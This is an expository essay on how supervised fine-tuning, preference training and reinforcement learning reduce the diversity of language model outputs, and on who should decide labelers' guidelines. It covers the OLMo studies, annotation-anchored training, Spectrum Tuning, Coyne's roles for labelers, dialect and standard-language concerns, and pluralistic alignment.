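All of these causes can operate in the same model, so it helps to measure variety after each stage of training.

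### Losses at each stage

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tracks an open model, OLMo 2 7B, through supervised fine-tuning and two later stages. The first is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The second is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. Variety fell at every stage on two sets of prompts, even after the researchers matched the answers for length.

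Karouzos and colleagues found a less regular pattern in a later model family, Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Three lines of models started from the same base model.

- *Think* learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models.
- *Instruct* started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
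- *RL-Zero* skipped demonstrations and preference pairs and went directly to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during fine-tuning, so preference training (DPO) was a minor cause of their loss. The Instruct models lost much more during DPO, apparently because they had more variety left when it began. They had started from the already narrow Think model, and their own fine-tuning recovered about 40 per cent of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery mainly to the more varied sources of the Instruct data. They acknowledge that retraining an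 already narrow model may have its own effects, and the two datasets also differed in their tasks and format.

On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after training, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, much like model B's ten ways to describe time as a river. But a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so users who want only one story might gladly accept the loss of variety.

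Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by comparing diversity among all answers with diversity among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent for another. Training had therefore removed mostly legitimate variation in instruction following and mathematics, and mostly errors in programming.

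RL-Zero kept far more variety but was a much worse assistant. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think. Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's reasoning before it answers caused its loss of variety. When they suppressed the reasoning, its answers became less accurate but generally no more varied, so the loss came from what the model had learned.

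### How much guidelines could explain

None of these studies changes only the labeler guidelines and retrains the model. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues come closer by changing only the variety of the training data. They drew training sets with 5, 14 or 48 topics from a collection of machine-written short stories, with about 200,000 stories in each set. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote about a narrower range of topics.

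If a guideline makes the demonstrations less varied, the model's responses will probably become less varied too. But the experiment changed the topics directly, without labelers or rules, so it can't show how much a real style guide narrows what people write. A guide might narrow layout a great deal and ideas very little.

The Think models are evidence against blaming labeler guidelines for most of the loss of variety. Other models wrote all their demonstrations, so no labeler guidelines applied, yet fine-tuning still removed 62 per cent of the Think models' semantic diversity. The models that wrote the demonstrations may have learned some habits from data that people wrote under guidelines, but that effect is at most indirect.

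House styles are also an unlikely explanation for much of the sameness these studies measure. A rule that answers should be formal, or that lists need an introduction, would not lead a model to compare time to a river. A policy on neutrality could plausibly narrow the values a model expresses, and a rule on refusals certainly narrows how it responds to borderline requests. So guidelines probably account for a good deal of the sameness in tone, layout and policy, but much less of the sameness in ideas.

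A direct test of how a house style affects variety would be fairly simple but expensive. Researchers could randomly assign labelers to two groups and give both the same prompts and accuracy rules, but give only one group a house style. They would then train a separate copy of the same base model on each group's demonstrations and measure how much the models' answers vary in form and content. Several labelers in each group should answer every prompt, so that researchers could compare the variety in the models' answers with the variety in the labelers' answers.

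### Annotation-anchored training

Springer and colleagues also propose *annotation-anchored training*, a way to fine-tune a model without narrowing its ideas. They observed that ordinary fine-tuning changes both what a model writes about and how it writes. Their method tries to change only how it writes. The annotations are short tags that describe a text, such as its topic or location, and are unrelated to labelers' judgements.

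In symbols, the aim is a model that answers prompt x with text y according to

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where z is a set of tags. R, the choice of tags, should come from pretraining, the first round of training on general text. Q, the way of writing an answer once the model has chosen the tags, should come from the demonstrations. The method has four steps.

1. A language model reads the pretraining documents in small pieces and writes tags for each piece.
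2. The new model trains on this text with the tags in front of each piece, so it learns to predict tags as well as ordinary text.
3. During fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the answer, and the answer. The researchers mask the tags from the loss as well as the prompt.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes its own tags, then an answer to match. The software can hide the tags.

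In ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained on a thousand stories about princesses learns both how to write a story and that stories are about princesses. Here the model mainly learns how to write a story when the tags specify a princess, and it can still choose other tags, such as Baghdad or a crime wave. The masking removes the direct pressure to copy the tags in the demonstrations, but training can still change which tags the model chooses, because the same parameters produce the tags and the answers. To keep the format stable, the researchers trained the model on the names of the tags, but not their values, in 0.3 per cent of examples.

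Springer and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. They asked the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", had a language model label eight features of each story, such as genre, location and main character, and averaged the entropies of those features.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
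| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

At the largest size, the method prevented about 85 per cent of the loss. Both the tagged pretraining and the tags written when answering were necessary. When the same model answered without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01.

The method had little effect on standard tests. The largest annotation-anchored model averaged 62.3 per cent on knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, and solved 36.4 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 35.4. Its stories also balanced quality and variety better, according to ratings by a language model. But one of the paper's sample stories jumps from a soaring crime rate to a decline in medicine, so some of the added variety may be incoherence.

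The method adds most of its computing time before fine-tuning. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on a machine with eight high-end processors, while pretraining the largest model took two days. The same tags can be reused for models of any size, so tagging adds proportionally less computing time for larger models. But a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing model, because it brought little benefit without tagged pretraining.

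In principle, the method suits a developer who wants a consistent voice and varied ideas, because the demonstrations still teach the model how to write. The developer may need to leave out the style tags on the researchers' list, since a model that selected "informal" could break a house style that requires formality. The method is a poor fit for refusals, because there the developer wants to change what the model does as well as how it words the answer.

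### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, changed the fine-tuning data and left pretraining as it was. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, all tasks with many possible outputs. Some consist of one person's survey answers, others of poems in a particular form or random draws from a set of numbers.

1. The software picks a task and starts a training sequence with a description of it.
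2. It adds many outputs from that task in random order, each with its question or other input if it has one.
3. In about a fifth of the sequences, it leaves out the description, so the model has to work out the task from the outputs. The first output then doesn't count towards the loss, because the model has nothing to base it on.
4. The model trains on the outputs, not the descriptions or inputs, for a single pass through the data.

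The first output after a description could be any of many good ones, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them. It can then use earlier outputs to predict later ones. After five survey answers from a religious conservative, for example, it should assign more probability to a similar sixth answer. Because Spectrum Tuning keeps each person's answers together, the model can learn to tell people apart instead of averaging them, which is what it does when trained on ordinary demonstrations.

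Sorensen and colleagues measured the results on 22 tasks with many valid answers that software could check. They sampled 100 answers for each task and counted the distinct valid ones, so repetition and nonsense both lowered the count. The figures below are averages over models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Description and three examples |
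|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Given only a description of the task, the pretrained models produced valid answers less than 20 per cent of the time. The instruction-tuned models produced valid answers over 70 per cent of the time but kept repeating the same ones. The spectrum-tuned models produced valid answers over 60 per cent of the time, and about half of those were distinct. When the pretrained models were also given three examples, they came much closer to the spectrum-tuned models, so much of the variety was there before any fine-tuning.

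The results also bear on how well users can get a model to adopt a different style or outlook. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples of how a particular person or source had responded before and tested how well they predicted the next response. Instruction tuning made the models significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained models and sometimes did better. A standard assistant may therefore be worse than the pretrained model at imitating a user's writing samples, although predicting survey answers differs from writing in someone's style.

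Spectrum-tuned models are less capable assistants, however. On general tests, they performed about as well as pretrained models and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. When people evaluated answers to open-ended chat requests, the spectrum-tuned Gemma model produced more distinct valid answers than the pretrained or instruction-tuned version on one set of 100 prompts. On a second set, it did no better than the pretrained version, though both beat the instruction-tuned one. Many requests in the second set had exact requirements, such as answering in five words, that the spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and covering the whole range of good ones may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

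## Who should decide what a good answer looks like

The projects described so far narrowed their labelers' answers in different places and by different means.

| Dataset | What the project fixed | How it enforced this | What labelers could vary | How it checked agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Helpfulness first in the training data; handling of sensitive text | Screening test, written instructions, chat room | Layout and most of the tone | With researchers at hiring; between labelers, about 73% |
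| Anthropic's comparisons | A polite, friendly and honest assistant | Written instructions, daily messages | The meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" | With researchers on one sample, about 63%; no filtering by agreement |
| OpenAssistant | Polite, concise, friendly and safety-aware replies | Public guidelines, ranking by other volunteers | Prompts; more than one reply to a prompt | Several people ranked the same replies; the project merged the rankings |
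| LIMA | One assistant's voice | Researchers selected, edited or wrote the answers | Prompts and subjects | No score for the training answers |
| Llama 2-Chat | Harmlessness first; clear and truthful answers | Entry tests, reviewers who could edit | Much of each writer's own style | With Meta's judgements, in the entry tests |
| PLLuM | Formal register, neutrality, layout for each task | Four weeks' training, weekly meetings, review of every example | Prompts and role-play | No score for written answers; a test against experts for preference data |
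| ChatGPT (2022 rules) | Refusals and political neutrality | Written rules, weekly meetings | Cases outside the broad categories | No published figure |

Each project can be consistent and still differ from the others. Suppose a user asks how to fast for ten days. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first, so they would probably have explained how. Kilcher and colleagues modelled OpenAssistant's rules on informed consent and preferred explaining a danger to refusing whole categories of request, so its volunteers should also have warned the user. A strict ChatGPT reviewer might have treated the question as self-harm and favoured a refusal. Agreement among a project's labelers doesn't show which policy is best, and none of the checks in the last column measured whether users agreed with the rules.

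### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what they want labelers' judgements for. He distinguishes three roles.

- *Extension.* Labelers apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. If the designers dislike a labeler's decision, they have no reason not to overrule it.
- *Evidence.* Labelers tell the designers something they may not know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers who disagree then have a reason to reconsider.
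- *Authority.* Labelers' choices count because of who the labelers are, even if nobody can show that they are right. A single paid worker has no such standing. A group might have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents to its decisions.

A developer should run the project differently in each case.

| Role | Whom to select | Sample question | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
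|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare labelers with the designers and with one another | One verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare labelers with one another | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Not by agreement | The share of people who hold each view |
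| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Not by agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

Condorcet's jury theorem partly explains why labelers' judgements should be combined differently for questions of fact and questions about a community's views. If 11 labelers judge a factual question independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, so a developer can reasonably keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. But suppose the question is whether a community finds a word offensive, and 60 per cent of its members do. If the developer records only "offensive", the data loses how opinion was divided, which is what the developer was trying to learn.

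Projects that can't use agreement between labelers still need a way to catch careless work. They could ask the same labeler a few questions twice, which tests attention without requiring labelers to share a view.

Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because a panel doesn't represent the public if the developer removes members who disagree with the developer. Extension and evidence usually conflict too. He allows an exception where the designers want labelers to apply someone else's standard, such as a community's idea of what is offensive. The designers should then select people who know that standard, even if those people disagree with the designers.

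### Which role the labelers had

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers selected labelers who agreed with them, and the researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's comparisons as evidence because Bai and colleagues left the criteria to their crowdworkers and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

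The InstructGPT classification is convincing. Anthropic's data is harder to classify, because its researchers wanted to test training methods and may not have needed a view about whose judgement should count. The crowdworkers were also too few and too similar to be good evidence of what the public thought, and Anthropic didn't choose them for expert knowledge.

By the same criteria, Llama 2, PLLuM and ChatGPT's 2022 rules are mostly extension. So is LIMA, whose researchers did much of the work themselves. OpenAssistant is harder to place. Anyone could join, which suggests authority, but volunteers had to rank replies by guidelines they had no say in, regardless of their own beliefs.

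Examples of authority are rarer. Coyne's main example is *jury learning*, a method that models each labeler separately and lets a developer choose which groups' judgements count and in what proportion. Even this fits his definition only loosely, because the developer picks the jury and could choose proportions that produce the result it already wanted.

### What changes when labelers write the answers

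Coyne writes about preference data, where labelers judge existing answers. Demonstrations, which labelers write themselves, fit the extension model well. Designers can describe the answer they want, test prospective labelers by having them write sample answers, and correct the drafts. If another labeler would have written much the same answer, it doesn't matter much which one received the prompt.

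The other roles are more difficult. A developer can count votes for answer A and answer B, but can't combine two essays by majority vote. When each prompt has a single reference answer, whoever receives the prompt decides that answer, subject to review. The answer is poor evidence of what a community would say, because nobody else answered the same prompt. It is even weaker as an exercise of authority, since Coyne denies that a lone labeler has any.

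Writing an answer also takes more skill than choosing one. A representative sample of the public will include people who write badly or don't know the answer, but selecting for education, as PLLuM did, makes the group less representative. Review raises a similar problem, because it is an editor's job to correct labelers who stand in for the designers, but when labelers represent the public, an editor who rewrites their answers overrules them.

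A better arrangement would separate making the rules from writing the answers. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses written principles and a language model applies them. Human writers could take the model's place. For example, a public panel might decide how an assistant should handle questions about abortion, and trained labelers could then write answers under the panel's rules. Those labelers would extend the panel's judgement instead of the company's, so measuring their agreement would make sense again.

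### Do vague instructions mix several aims?

Coyne describes three ways in which a project can confuse these roles.

- *Self-defeat:* one part of the project works against another, as when a developer wants a community's views but removes labelers who disagree with its own.
- *Fragmentation:* the instructions are so vague that some labelers follow company policy, some follow community standards and others follow their own opinions.
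- *Misattribution:* the developer describes labelers as independent experts or representatives but keeps most of the control, so that it seems less responsible for the results than it is.

His example of fragmentation is a sentence telling InstructGPT's labelers to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He thinks labelers wouldn't know whose idea of these qualities to apply. The quotation makes the instructions look vaguer than they were. The sentence comes from the instructions for final evaluations, which go on to define each quality, give examples and explain how to weigh one against another.

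Still, the fuller text mixes aims. Labelers must follow the designers' rule against assuming that "football" means the American game. They must also make a factual prediction about which of two bad outputs is more likely to harm an end user. In borderline cases, they must consider which output they would rather receive themselves, which is a personal preference. This isn't necessarily a fault, because different questions may call for different kinds of judgement. But when a labeler has to combine all of these in one ranking, nobody can later tell which consideration decided the result.

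Another part of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* supports Coyne better. In a separate task, labelers rated toxicity from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 meant that a text was slightly toxic "or could be considered toxic by some people". One labeler might give a joke a 1 because she finds it mildly toxic, while another who finds it harmless might give it a 1 because he expects others to object. The same score can therefore reflect either a labeler's own judgement or a guess about other people's.

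The researchers had already had a similar problem with harm. Early in the project, labelers judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the text contains violence or denigrates a protected class.

Coyne also suggests that mixed aims may partly explain low agreement between labelers. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the InstructGPT figures, since the answers being compared may have been close in quality. Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment is better evidence, because members of its control group seem to have fallen back on their own views.

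Coyne's argument that InstructGPT was self-defeating is less persuasive. He objects that OpenAI selected labelers partly by asking them which groups they could identify sensitive speech for, although the rest of the project was extension. But the researchers wanted labelers who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, so the question seems to fall under Coyne's own exception for designers who want to apply someone else's standard. It conflicts instead with another part of the same screening test, which measured whether candidates flagged the same texts as the researchers, so a candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

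### Different people for different questions

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the right role for each. Designers may decide whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and a community should be the source on what its members find offensive. The public should have binding input on politically controversial questions.

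A single score for "helpfulness" can combine accuracy, coherence, complexity and length. If labelers score these separately, a developer can discount their taste in length without also discounting their knowledge of medicine.

But someone still has to weigh the dimensions when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that any single reward already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them, and that developers can decide them by extension, evidence or authority, like anything else. That is true, but it leaves open who chooses among those options, and in practice it will be the developer.

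His political example also shows how hard it is to divide the questions. He would have the public decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A panel could reasonably decide how an assistant should discuss the dispute. But if it chose refusal, a user who asked about the result would not be told, because enough other people disliked the true answer. Public input is much more appropriate for questions about values, such as whether an assistant should volunteer an opinion on abortion.

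Responsibility for written demonstrations is particularly hard to divide, because one answer contains facts, values and style. A project could have a doctor check the facts, a panel set the policy and an editor fix the prose, but the editor might still change the policy by accident. For instance, an editor applying PLLuM's rule against categorical statements could turn "this is cruel" into a report of public opinion while only meaning to correct the tone.

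### Is style neutral?

Coyne argues that style should be left to designers because no tone is objectively correct and outsiders have no moral claim to be consulted. This is reasonable for exclamation marks, but less so for grammar and register, which can signal people's class, education and nationality.

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, argue that "standard" English is an abstraction that no real community speaks, rather than a neutral form from which other varieties depart, and that its prestige comes from its association with powerful people. They describe a study of language models' responses to eight other varieties, including Jamaican, Scottish and African American English. The responses lost at least 84 per cent of each variety's linguistic features. Speakers also found more stereotyping, more condescension and poorer comprehension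 than in responses to standard English.

An assistant can reply in standard English and still understand every dialect, so the poor comprehension isn't a matter of house style. Designers' right to choose how a model writes doesn't justify a model that misunderstands Jamaican users.

It is harder to decide whether the assistant should answer in the user's dialect. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used African American English. Imitating a dialect can turn into caricature and can help outsiders pose as members of a community. But always replying in standard English implies to some users that their way of speaking is out of place, and may push them to change it. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct behaviour, and ask who has the authority to choose.

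Smith and colleagues recognise that shared standards help people from different places understand one another and can make administration and education easier. But they object that these benefits have never been evenly distributed, and that a language model could support many varieties of a language without requiring everybody to use the same one. This is a good objection to a rule that allows only one variety, but it is weaker against a default that users can change.

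Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, claims that labeling instructions contribute to the problem because developers ask for correctness and consistency, which leads labelers to promote standard English. The published guidelines partly support this claim. PLLuM's labelers were told to use "formal, grammatically correct Polish", according to the summary that Kocoń and colleagues print. In the InstructGPT excerpt, OpenAI asks only for clear language and sensitivity to readers in different countries, although labelers may well have assumed that clear language meant standard English.

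An assistant's recognisable house style can also make honest writers who never use it look like cheats. After ChatGPT became known for the word "delve", the investor Paul Graham wrote that its appearance in an e-mail was a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. Many people from Nigeria and other countries objected that they had learned such words at school. Some commentators blamed African labelers for ChatGPT's use of the word. Ugwuanyi checked a corpus of online news and found "delve into" most often in varieties such as Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English. Nigerian and Ghanaian English were outside the top group. This doesn't rule out an influence from labelers, who may write quite differently from journalists.

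PLLuM raises a further problem for Coyne's argument. It keeps English habits out by enforcing the Polish of style manuals, but Smith and colleagues warn that national AI projects can shift a language hierarchy instead of removing it. A private company's claim to choose its product's voice is also harder to apply to a public project that citizens paid for and may need to use.

So style rules can't be cleanly separated from values, but designers don't need public approval for every rule. It makes more sense to consider whether a rule changes what an answer claims or how well some people can use the assistant. Rules about bullet points and headings usually do neither. A rule that softens moral statements changes the claim, and a rule about dialect may affect how well some people can use the assistant. For rules like these, designers should at least find out what the affected people want instead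 of guessing, as the preference for mainstream English in the research on African American speakers suggests.

### The developer's responsibility

Developers have a good reply to some of this. Coyne points out that how a model talks to users affects the company's reputation, and perhaps its interest in its own speech. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company. If a representative panel had chosen an assistant's answers, the company could blame the panel for any harm those answers caused.

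This is a strong argument for letting the developer make the final decision about its product, but not for letting it decide without consulting anyone. A company can consult people, overrule them and still be accountable. OpenAI's 2025 public survey worked roughly like this. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about preferences but had no authority over the *Model Spec*. If OpenAI presented the revised rules as the public's decision, that would be misattribution.

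A developer's responsibility is also less clear when another company's model writes the demonstrations. Pęzik and colleagues limited their use of such demonstrations partly because the answers could carry over biases and preferences that conflicted with PLLuM's definition of neutrality. Developers who copy answers without checking them are still deciding what their assistant will say, though they may not know what those answers contain.

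### Three forms of pluralism

The other common reply is that a uniform default does little harm if users can ask for something else. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes letting users ask from two other ways a model could reflect different values when, for example, a user asks whether to move her elderly father into a care home against his wishes.

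- An *Overton-pluralistic* model covers all the reasonable answers, perhaps within one reply. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a religious tradition that emphasises duty to parents.
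- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30 per cent of that population would advise the move, so would 30 per cent of the model's answers.

Sorensen and colleagues note that distributional pluralism is closest to what supervised fine-tuning does in theory. It is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a poor policy for the woman with the elderly father, because her advice would depend on chance. It would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a general assistant has no obvious target population. Keeping every labeler's opinion in the training data is therefore not always the best way to respect disagreement.

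An Overton-pluralistic answer presents several views within a single reply. This fits easily with a single reference and a house style, since every labeler can follow the same rule. OpenAssistant's requirement of at least two viewpoints was a simple version. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with this approach, because long chatbot answers often include several perspectives anyway. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce such answers, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

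It is hard to decide which answers are reasonable. If the list includes too many, the model gives a false balance between good and bad answers. Listing several answers in one reply also doesn't add variety in style, because a reply can't sensibly be both formal and casual, even if it can contain three opinions about care homes.

Steerability is more promising for style. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a form of user sovereignty. InstructGPT's researchers also suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences. A developer could keep PLLuM's formal Polish as the default and let the student who failed her driving test ask for a friendlier reply.

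Asking a model for a different variety of English doesn't always work. Ugwuanyi describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 rewrote an academic abstract in "Nigerian English" and exaggerated it, borrowing heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. He also cites the linguist Christian Mair, who observed that ChatGPT often slipped back into American English after a request for British English. These are anecdotes, and newer models may do better. But in the Spectrum Tuning experiments, instruction tuning often made models harder to steer. Training on a house style could therefore weaken the flexibility that developers cite to defend that style.

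A successful imitation of values can also be misleading. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed organisations' own decision policies. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final outputs even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. A user who asks for advice from her religious tradition might likewise get the expected conclusion for the wrong reasons, and then bad advice on her next question. This matters less when a user asks for a casual tone, because the wording itself is what the user wants.

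Even when steering works, the default matters, because the users whose speech differs most from it have to steer most often. Developers could reduce this burden with a setting that carries over between conversations, as long as people from those users' communities have checked that the result isn't a caricature.

### Making public input count

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a model can offer many answers while still relying on one fixed set of categories. For example, more varied answers wouldn't change PLLuM's classification of questions about the model's preferences as "adversarial". The paper treats labels as a record of who had the authority to define what mattered.

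Consultation can also be a formality. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on planning public spaces, warns that participation doesn't make a system legitimate unless it comes with shared power, resources and institutional commitments. A panel that comments on finished guidelines, with no right to a response, would not meet these conditions even if it were perfectly representative.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* accepts that public bodies must make decisions, and proposes a "provisional consensus" in which they give public reasons, record dissent and leave a way to reopen the question. Labeler guidelines could easily adopt this. Next to each contested rule, a project could publish who chose it, which alternatives labelers or users preferred, and what evidence would lead to a change. Labelers would still write to one rule, so the assistant could remain consistent while the disagreement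 stayed on record. Rulings made in a private chat room would have to go into the same public record, or outsiders could not challenge them.
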